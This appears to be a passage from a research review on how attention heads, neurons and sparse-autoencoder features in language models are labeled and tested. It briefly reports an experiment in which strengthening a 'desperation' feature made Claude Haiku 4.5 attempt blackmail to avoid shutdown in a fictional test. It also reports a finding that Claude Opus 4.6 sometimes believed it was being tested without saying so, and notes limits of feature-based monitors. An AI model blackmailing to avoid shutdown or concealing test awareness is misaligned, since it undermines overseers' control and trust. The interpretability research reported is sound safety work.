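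| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | violet | lamp | seven | violet |
| Preceding word, copied by the first head | none | violet | lamp | seven |
| Induction head's weight at position 4 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The query at the second "violet" matches the key at "lamp" because "lamp" followed the first "violet". The head's output is therefore mostly information about "lamp", which raises that word's score.

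*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens (words or pieces of words). A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Random tokens suit this test because the model can't complete the sequence from phrases it memorized in training.

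The researchers then made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same point that this measure jumped. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump moved too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. But for large models they had mainly correlations, and they called the evidence for their hypothesis preliminary and indirect.

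*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a competing way to label attention heads. Suppose a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Peru". Researchers average a head's output over many such prompts, then insert the average into a prompt with the capitals shuffled. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head seems to carry information about which task to do. Adding up the averages from the heads with the largest effect gives a "function vector", which can make the model do the task without useful examples.

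Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When they took the top 2% of heads of each kind, the two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than at least 90% of all heads. Removing induction heads could therefore do damage only because some of them also carry function vectors. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other.

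| Heads removed | Effect on accuracy after ten examples of a task | Effect on the advantage of the 500th token over the 50th |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Little more than removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect, in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrows with size |
| Function-vector heads | A large drop | The smaller effect |

Much of the disagreement with the 2022 study thus comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities. Model size also matters, because in the smallest model the two kinds of head contributed about equally to learning from examples.

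The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on tasks with examples, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. They used different tasks for choosing heads and for testing them, which removes the most obvious circularity but does not remove this advantage. The results are strong evidence against the large causal claim about induction heads. They are weaker evidence of how function-vector heads work, because that label describes what a head's output can do, not how the head computes it.

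Labels can also go out of date during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads began to emerge at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had scored highly on induction earlier, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt think induction may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads are polysemantic and still do both jobs, but think this fits less well with the damage done by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores.

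Even an accurate label may not describe what the model uses the head for. Wang and colleagues found induction heads among the 26 heads in their sentence task. There, the induction heads' output mainly signals that "John" has already appeared, and the model uses that signal to avoid repeating "John" rather than to predict the word that followed it.

### The head that works against the right answer

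Two heads in GPT-2 small made the right name less likely in the sentences about Mary and John. Like the name movers, they attended to names, but they lowered the score of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues called them "negative name mover heads" and speculated that they help the model hedge, so that it is less confident when it is wrong. Of the two, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) turned out to be the stronger case for a new name.

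In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it does much the same with all kinds of words. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favor "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes the model more likely to predict the correct word, "war". The researchers call this copy suppression.

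They first sampled from the 5% of predictions that accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model, and 80% of the sample fit the description. They also studied the head's parameters, which does not depend on a choice of texts. For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token would put it among the ten that the head suppresses most.

To estimate how much of the head's behavior the new label covers, they removed everything from its output except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

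share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains / change when the head's direct contribution is removed)

The label accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. This is unusually strong support for a label, since it comes from general text and includes an estimate of what the label leaves out. The figure covers only what the head sends straight to the output, although most of its effect on prediction errors is direct. McDougall and colleagues can't say exactly when the head will suppress a word, or by how much.

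The old measurements were accurate, but "name mover" was the wrong description, because names are just one kind of word that a model might wrongly repeat. The new label also explains why other researchers had found heads that do the opposite of induction, lowering the score of the token that followed the current one last time. Head 10.7 also ranked first among GPT-2 small's heads on the test for this behavior. The hedging idea may still be partly right. Removing the head's direct contribution turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but the researchers don't know why such heads form.

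Copy suppression also complicates the ablations used to label heads. If a researcher removes the name movers, head 10.7 and its partner have less to suppress, so the model's score for the right answer falls less than it otherwise would. These two heads account for 39% of the model's compensation in this task. Other heads start copying the name only after the name movers are removed. As in the brain, such compensation can make a component look less important than it normally is.

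The old name is still used despite the correction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5, which calls head 10.7 a "negative name mover" that suppresses John, the subject of the sentence. This is wrong even by the 2022 account, in which the head suppresses Mary. A reader who knew only the name might make the same mistake.

### New datasets, new answer words and new languages

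To label a film review after seeing a few examples, a model has to work out that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", then choose the one that fits. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads for each step. Their "task-recognition heads" push the model toward the set of possible answers, and the "task-learning heads" favor the right answer over the others.

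Removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads cut the share of responses that were possible answers, right or wrong, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of task-learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. As expected from the labels, the model still usually gave possible answers but chose the wrong one more often.

The researchers then identified the heads separately on seven datasets and compared the results for all 21 pairs. Task-recognition heads and induction heads overlapped considerably between datasets, but task-learning heads varied widely. "Task-learning head" is therefore better understood as a role that different heads fill in different tasks.

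Task-recognition heads found with film reviews carried over well, though not perfectly, to other datasets. Removing them cut the Llama models' accuracy to nearly zero on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, which have answers such as "true" and "false". The effect was weaker on two other datasets and in the Qwen models. It was also much weaker when the examples used arbitrary labels such as 0 and 1 as answers. The heads seem to serve many sets of ordinary answer words, a narrower role than recognizing tasks in general.

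Removing induction heads did serious damage in these experiments, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but the two teams defined induction heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt tested heads on repeated random tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if it attended strongly to the answer words in a prompt with examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that some important heads meet the second criterion but not the first, so they count as induction heads only under Yang and colleagues' definition. Yang and colleagues also didn't exclude heads that belonged to both groups before removing them.

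Switching to another language is a larger change. Retrieval heads attend to a fact in a long text while the model copies it into an answer. Researchers first identified them in English. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans.

| Model | Retrieval heads / all heads | Found in all five languages | Found in only one |
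|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 203 / 784 | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 / 1,024 | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi 3.5 3B | 212 / 1,024 | 41.5% | 25.9% |

The overlap could be larger than it looks. The threshold for qualifying was an average score of only 0.01 out of 1, so weak heads could score just above it in one language and just below it in another.

When the text and the answer were in different languages, a partly separate set of heads did the retrieval. Patel and colleagues call these "retrieval-transition heads" because they link a word in one language to its counterpart in another. In Qwen, only two of the 15 strongest retrieval-transition heads in English were also among the 15 strongest ordinary retrieval heads. Blocking 25 retrieval-transition heads lowered Llama's accuracy on two reasoning tests by an average of 37.3 percentage points, compared with 19.5 for ordinary retrieval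 heads.

Those tests used one language at a time, so nothing needed translating. The researchers suggest that models reason internally in something close to English and have to convert the result. That could explain the damage in German, but it doesn't as easily explain the damage in English, where Llama's accuracy on one test fell from 43.6% to 11.4%. The heads probably do more than the task they are named for.

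### Moving the clue to a word's meaning

"Lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. They studied two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. They kept heads whose attention to that word grew during training as the model's internal distinctions between meanings came closer to people's judgments.

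The clue came immediately before the noun in every original sentence, so a head that always attends to the previous word would have seemed to specialize in meaning. In three further tests, Rivière and Trott compared attention to the clue with attention to preceding words in general, inserted filler between the clue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", and used other parts of speech as clues, such as the verb in "He polished the case" or "He filed the case".

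In the small model, one of the two main candidates attended mostly to "of" in "sort of lamb", so it was largely following position. The other still attended to the clue, but neither worked reliably across parts of speech. The larger model had several heads that passed all the tests reasonably well, so "disambiguation head" describes them better than it describes the heads in the small model.

The causal evidence, however, is stronger for the small model. Removing the candidate heads clearly reduced its agreement with people's judgments, by about 30 times as much as in the larger model. In the larger model the effect was tiny and disappeared in the best-performing layer, perhaps because other heads do the same work. The label therefore fits best in the larger model, which depends less on the individual heads. Rivière and Trott also note that they haven't tested unambiguous nouns. If the same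 heads attend to "marinated" in "marinated pork", they connect nouns with their descriptions even when there is nothing to disambiguate.

### Heads with more than one job

A head may pass a test for one function and also serve several others. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, looked for such heads in four models translating text whose translation depends on earlier sentences. For example, German has three words for "it", and the right one depends on the noun that "it" replaces.

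The researchers distinguish three things that people might mean by a head's function:

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| The head attends to the relevant word | Measure its average attention |
| The model needs the head to attend there | Cut that attention to 1% and see whether accuracy falls |
| The model benefits if the head attends there | Raise that attention to 99% and see whether accuracy rises |

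They concentrated on the third test, across 50 kinds of translation problem. Making some heads attend to any of several links between words improved translation, so a label based on one link would have missed the others. The average attention that a head gave to a link did not necessarily predict whether it affected accuracy. A response claim about attention is therefore weak evidence for a causal claim. But, like electrical stimulation of the brain, forcing a head to put 99% of its attention on one word shows only what the head can do.

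In a broader survey that did not start from a particular task, Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of the model Mistral-7B attended in passages from four novels. The survey divided attention among 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token, to an earlier copy of the current token, or to the token that followed it last time.

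Oskin first set aside "sinks", mainly tokens at the start of a text that absorb attention when a head has nothing useful to copy. Sinks received 60% of all attention. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the rest. He classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

This is a serious problem for the idea that each head has one job, but the figures depend on how finely one divides the jobs. When Oskin merged the 12 operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure examples of local attention. An average over all positions can also hide a head that specializes in a rare operation. Induction and copying together received only about 6% of the attention outside sinks. Yet a simple rule that used 16 copying heads to predict whatever followed the earlier occurrence they attend to improved predictions of the model's next word more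 than any rule that ignored attention.

### Labels that carried over

Oskin also checked whether those copying heads would replicate, by choosing the 16 best on each half of the novels separately. Thirteen heads were in both sets. The label held for new books, but the test used only novels and one model.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found a head that worked on every version of a task. They had seven models complete short lines of code that needed one, two, three or four closing brackets, treating each number as a sub-task. For each head, they checked whether its output favored the right number of brackets over the other three. Across the seven models, 145 heads reached 70% accuracy on exactly one sub-task, 22 on two, one on three and one on all four.

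The head that could do all four sub-tasks was in CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code. It was almost 100% accurate on each, while the whole model averaged 96%, so less reliable components can evidently outweigh a good one. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open, which makes sense for a head that closes brackets.

Rai and colleagues then ranked heads and neurons by how reliably they worked and strengthened the output of the best ones. Some models went from 0% accuracy to around 100% without losing general coding ability. This is good causal evidence for the top-ranked components as a group, but the prompts varied only the number to print and the depth of the brackets. The name "bracket-closing head" is fair for code like this, and longer programs with brackets inside strings or comments would test it further.

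There is some evidence that the label "copy suppression" applies beyond GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues ran one of their tests on the parameters of GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that did the most to steer the model away from the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They found weaker signs of copy suppression in some Pythia models, but haven't worked out the mechanism there.

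Researchers also do not seem to have created these categories simply by choosing certain tasks. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, calculated each head's average behavior for each type of token, then ranked heads by how far they depart from it in particular texts. Heads that earlier researchers had linked to in-context learning clustered at the top. Because the ranking used no task, it independently supports treating these heads as special, though it does not support each of their names.

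Adler and colleagues also replaced every head in partly trained Pythia models with its average behavior. Early in training, the altered models predicted real text as well as the originals, but their performance diverged around the time induction heads appear. Induction therefore seems to mark a real change in how the models work, even if induction heads are not the main reason large models learn from examples.

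### Whether to keep naming heads

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to the whole practice of naming attention heads by task. They write that it produces an "ever-growing but discrete dictionary" with no general principle behind it. A list of names can't show how closely two heads are related or how one turned into another. The names also depend on how heads attend in particular inputs, and many heads are polysemantic. Three of the researchers had introduced task-recognition and task-learning heads a year earlier.

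One proposal is to describe a head by its parameters. One table of numbers determines which positions match, and another determines what the head copies. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, breaks each table into directions ordered by how strongly the table responds to them. Information passes easily between two words only if they activate corresponding directions in both tables. Each head then has a position in a continuous space, and similar heads lie close together.

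This would suit a head that gradually changes from induction to carrying function vectors, because researchers could measure how far it has changed. It also doesn't require choosing a task first. But the parameters show only which words a head could link, so researchers still need real text to see which links the model uses. Cho and colleagues explain the directions in words with automated descriptions like those for features, which raise the same questions about evidence.

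Names remain useful because they let researchers look for the same kind of head in another model and state a claim clearly enough for someone else to refute it. McDougall and colleagues could correct "negative name mover" because Wang and colleagues had said which head they meant, what it did and on which sentences. "Induction head" caused more confusion because researchers kept the name while changing the test. The case for replacing names with the continuous description would be stronger if that description were better than a head's name at predicting the effect of removing the head on new text.

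## Labels for neurons and features in AI models

A large language model has about a thousand attention heads but hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and a sparse autoencoder can extract millions of features from it. Researchers can't study each neuron or feature as closely as McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7, so they usually have another language model write the labels.

Most of a transformer's neurons are in layers that alternate with the attention layers. At each position in the text, a neuron computes one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the model's list of numbers for that position. A label can describe what activates the neuron or what it adds, but most describe only what activates it.

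### Writing and scoring a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the usual procedure for labeling neurons. The team showed GPT-4 the texts that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and had it write a short description. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each word of test texts. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. The team published descriptions and scores for about 300,000 neurons.

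Each score came from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. A description can do well on these and still miss most of the neuron's activity. Suppose that a neuron is active in 1,000 of 100,000 texts:

| What the text contains | Number of texts | Activation in each | Share of the neuron's total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song title | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| A date | 150 | 6 | 30% |
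| A clause from a contract | 800 | 2 | 53% |

The texts with the highest activations all contain song titles, so GPT-4 writes "song titles". The five top texts match this description. The five random texts have a 95% chance of containing none of the dates or contract clauses that also activate the neuron. If they contain none, the description can get a perfect score even though it covers only 5% of the texts that activate the neuron.

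The score can also miss the opposite error, a description that is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", five random texts will expose the mistake only about 0.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues therefore looked for both errors directly. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each description, a language model listed words and phrases that should activate the neuron and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a large collection of texts for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

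On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the examples that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. It also responded to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

The descriptions still contained information, since randomly paired descriptions and neurons scored about zero on a combined measure of both errors. But among these 300 neurons, a higher original score didn't predict fewer errors. The test was also strict in counting any activation above zero as a response. If weak activations hardly affect what the model does, a description that misses them may still be useful.

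### One neuron, three apparent meanings

A description also depends on where the texts come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model from Google called BERT. They ran several collections of sentences through it and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each neuron. These are the results for neuron 221 in the last layer:

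| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They described events and began with a date |
| Novels | Someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or case |

The neurons the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections. Each pattern was clear enough to suggest a name, and someone who had used only one collection would have had little reason to doubt that name.

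The researchers also tested random directions, which mix the activity of many neurons in arbitrary proportions. Two people who examined the top sentences both found a pattern for 82% of the random directions, about the same as the 80% for neurons. They both found one in only 14% of sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Similarly, accurate descriptions of features in untrained models don't show that the models have learned anything.

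Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences produce similar activity, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space of possible activity. The sentences in a collection that lie farthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar. In another collection, the sentences farthest in the same direction come from a different part of the space.

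Some meaning did carry over. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. They did for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections. About 6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in both, roughly twice the share expected if the trends in the two collections were unrelated. This is a reason to test labels on several kinds of text rather than give up on them.

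The choice of concepts matters as well as the choice of texts. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched for neurons devoted to one diagnosis in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, here hospital emergency records. On their scale, a neuron associated with only one of the diagnoses tested would have a selectivity of 1, but none exceeded 0.73. In a follow-up, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, found that under 1% of neurons were significantly selective by a related measure:

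selectivity = information about one concept / sum of the information about each concept tested

Suppose a neuron scores 0.30 for one diagnosis and 0.01 for each of the others. Its selectivity is 0.57 if researchers test 24 diagnoses, but only 0.08 if they test 354. The follow-up used 24 broad diagnoses and 354 specific ones, and the broad ones did receive higher selectivity scores.

### An artificial Spider-Man neuron

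Some labels still fit after a much larger change than a new collection of texts. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and his colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a CLIP neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and the written word "spider". For comparison, the paper also describes a neuron in an older image network that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

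The same kind of evidence supported the name "Halle Berry neuron" in a human patient. Lines, colors or textures alone can't easily explain a response to both a costume and a written word. But the neuron also responds to ordinary spiders and spider-themed icons, so a label that covers both the character and the animal would fit better than "Spider-Man neuron." The researchers didn't find an exact Jennifer Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they found one for the television show *Friends* that responds to her. It resembles the patient's cell that fired to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow.

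### Features that stay silent when their label applies

Sparse autoencoders can produce hard-to-notice gaps in a feature's responses. In 2024 David Chanin and his colleagues described one cause, which they called feature absorption. They looked for features that represent the first letter of a word and found one that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on some S words, such as "short".

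The cause is the pressure during training to use as few features as possible. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for everything else about the word "short". An autoencoder can represent the word in two ways:

| Features available | How it represents "short" | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| s and h | 1 × s + 1 × h | 2 |
| s and a combined feature, (s + h) | 1 × (s + h) | 1 |

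Both reproduce the model's activity exactly, but training favors the combined feature because it requires only one feature to be active. The feature for "short" has then absorbed the information about the first letter. The "starts with S" feature still works for other words, and its top examples all start with S, so they don't show that it misses "short".

Absorption can happen whenever one property implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with S. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models, and changing the number of features or how many could be active at once did not solve the problem. A monitor that relied only on a feature labeled "fraud" might miss cases of tax fraud, because that feature could fail to activate on them if a more specific feature had absorbed tax fraud.

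The text around a passage can also change which features are active. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the active features for 1,000 prompts before and after several kinds of change. Adding irrelevant or distracting context, or wrapping the prompt in a statement about language, changed the set of active features more than small local edits did. The labels may still be correct, since extra text gives the model more to represent, but researchers who plan to use a label in long and varied prompts need to test it in such prompts.

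The same paper compares two methods of selecting the features that respond to a change. The two methods' rankings of the overall size of the effects were almost identical (correlation 0.986), but the sets of features they selected had an average overlap of only about 0.70, equivalent to two sets of 20 features with about 16 in common. Two researchers could therefore agree on how strongly a model responds to a change and still name somewhat different features as responsible.

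### The renewed case for single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started the 2023 labeling project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. He divides each neuron's activations into two "poles", positive and negative. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By the most generous measure in the 2023 project, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

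Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards each of these cases as one idea with offshoots.

A label gains little support when researchers call an odd response an offshoot only after seeing it. The growth of the "diy" neuron is better evidence, because researchers can check earlier versions of the model to see whether the responses appeared in that order. They could also predict a neuron's next offshoot partway through training and see whether it appears.

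In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions more directly. They used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write the descriptions, then gave these to a separate judge model.

The judge could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, like comparing faces only with houses. For example, the researchers found that a neuron labeled "Colorado" also has a rare role involving tornadoes, which random passages would seldom reveal. Passages about other western states would be a harder test of the label.

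Their next test measured how much a description's errors affect the model's predictions. They switched off a neuron, which made the predictions worse, then replaced its real activations with ones the judge had guessed from the description. At high activations, this undid 73% of the reversible damage. Suppose switching off the neuron adds 10 units of error and the best possible replacement would remove 8. A typical description would then remove about 5.8. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives most weight to the activations that the model depends on.

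The descriptions also helped the agents write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Predicting that a new text will activate a neuron so strongly is riskier than recognizing existing examples, and the researchers could check these predictions on the neurons themselves. Lad and colleagues checked their descriptions of monkey neurons only with a predictive model.

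Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They argue that weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, therefore matter little. This partly answers Huang and colleagues' finding that descriptions miss half the cases, although the two teams studied different models and wrote their descriptions in different ways.

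A critique, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested part of this argument on other models. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every label were right, a person could not read the labels of all the neurons needed for one token.

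The same study found a problem with measuring selectivity in models that divide their neurons into groups, called experts, and send each token to only a few of those groups. An expert's neurons looked unusually selective when the researchers tested them only on the tokens sent to that expert. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers sorted the tokens into similar groups by another method. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The researchers haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and they haven't yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

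Another reply is that labels that work on the ordinary text researchers use may not be reliable in new situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of studying a model's internal parts is to anticipate harmful behavior in such situations.

### What a neuron adds to the answer

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still do the same thing in all of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the model's internal activity, which explains why it is useful for both, even though it looks polysemantic when judged by these texts. An automated description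 of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for labels based on output, but each case was a single occasion, so a neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) chose neurons using both what activates them and what they add to the model's computation. These neurons steered models' behavior about as well as methods that require training. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A label can therefore be accurate enough for steering but not for monitoring, because a monitor has to catch nearly every case, while steering only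 requires that changing the neuron have the expected effect.

### Steering as a test

Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature or neuron while the model runs, to see how its output changes. In the simplest version, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the model's activity, x:

new activity = x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If the feature's label is right, the output should change as the label predicts.

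Huang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind by swapping activations between prompts. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers swapped activations for groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the same topic, such as numbers, verbs or places.

On most tasks, neurons selected using GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though neurons for numbers had somewhat more. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect on every task. The model's neurons therefore carried the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones mattered. Changing a single neuron was not enough to change the answer as predicted on any task tested.

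In a better-known success in 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature also responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although Anthropic had trained the autoencoder only on text. The response to new kinds of input and the effect of strengthening the feature both support the label. However, Anthropic strengthened the feature far beyond its normal activity, so the experiment, like electrical stimulation of neurons, shows only what the feature can do.

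Comparing features with similar labels is a harder test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to mean "green". Both were active when researchers asked a model for the color of grass. They were also most active on similar examples, and both directly promoted words related to green. Weakening one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but weakening the other had no effect.

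The researchers then looked at which later features each one influenced. The one that had no effect in the earlier test mostly influenced features for hex codes, the six-character codes that stand for colors on web pages, so they asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, weakening the feature changed the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

This is unusually good evidence for a narrow label because the researchers used the label to predict an effect on a question they had not yet tried. The evidence would be even stronger if weakening the general "green" feature left the hex code unchanged. Such specific comparisons matter because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders did as well on average as ordinary ones at making targeted changes.

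Anthropic also tested whether descriptions can predict the effects of steering. The team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer.

| Information that Claude received about each feature | Average position of the right feature (0 = first, 1 = last) |
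|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the top examples that researchers normally use to label a feature barely helped. Information about later features helped more, but the rankings were still poor. The results show that two features can fit the same description and have different effects. They don't show how well descriptions predict steering in general, because ten groups is a small sample and the team chose features that were hard to tell apart.

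The difference can matter for safety. Anthropic examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the features made it attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. The team thinks the others concern talking about desperation rather than acting on it. To find out whether the model relies on the first feature when it attempts blackmail and no feature has been strengthened, researchers would need to weaken that feature in those cases.

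### Changing priorities at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Laboratories that helped develop these labels now give less priority to labeling every part of a model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These new priorities change what labels need to be good for, though they aren't evidence that the existing labels are wrong. An investigator needs to know what influenced a model on one occasion, and a label that is right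 on average may not be enough to establish that.

One newer method describes a model's activity at a given moment instead of labeling its parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to turn another model's activity into a written description, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported this finding with other methods.

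This avoids giving each feature one fixed name, but a description can still be wrong. Training rewards the two models for reconstructing the activity, not for writing true descriptions, so they could in principle come to use phrases that help the reconstruction but don't mean what a reader would take them to mean. To check a description such as "the model thinks this is a test", researchers could change it to say that the model thinks the situation is real, reconstruct the activity from the new version, and see whether the model then behaves accordingly.

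## What a well-supported label would need

Labels for brain cells and for parts of AI models go wrong in similar ways. Researchers in both fields name units based on responses to a narrow set of inputs, such as the view from one small platform or the questions on one website. Many units respond to more than one feature, so what a unit seems to do depends on what the experimenter varies. Brains and AI models are also redundant, so removing a unit may have little effect even if the system normally uses it.

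### What is easier to test in a model

AI researchers can do much more about these problems than neuroscientists can. The 2021 essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists their advantages. They can run millions of inputs through a model, record every unit without noise, and return later to find the same units unchanged. Neuroscientists record the few cells near an electrode and soon lose access to them. AI researchers can also read the strength of every connection in a model and study the same unit as colleagues elsewhere. For example, the essay's author and collaborators all know neuron 4c:447 in the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector.

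Interventions are also exact. In one project, researchers rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and swapped it in for the original, which nobody can do with a brain area.

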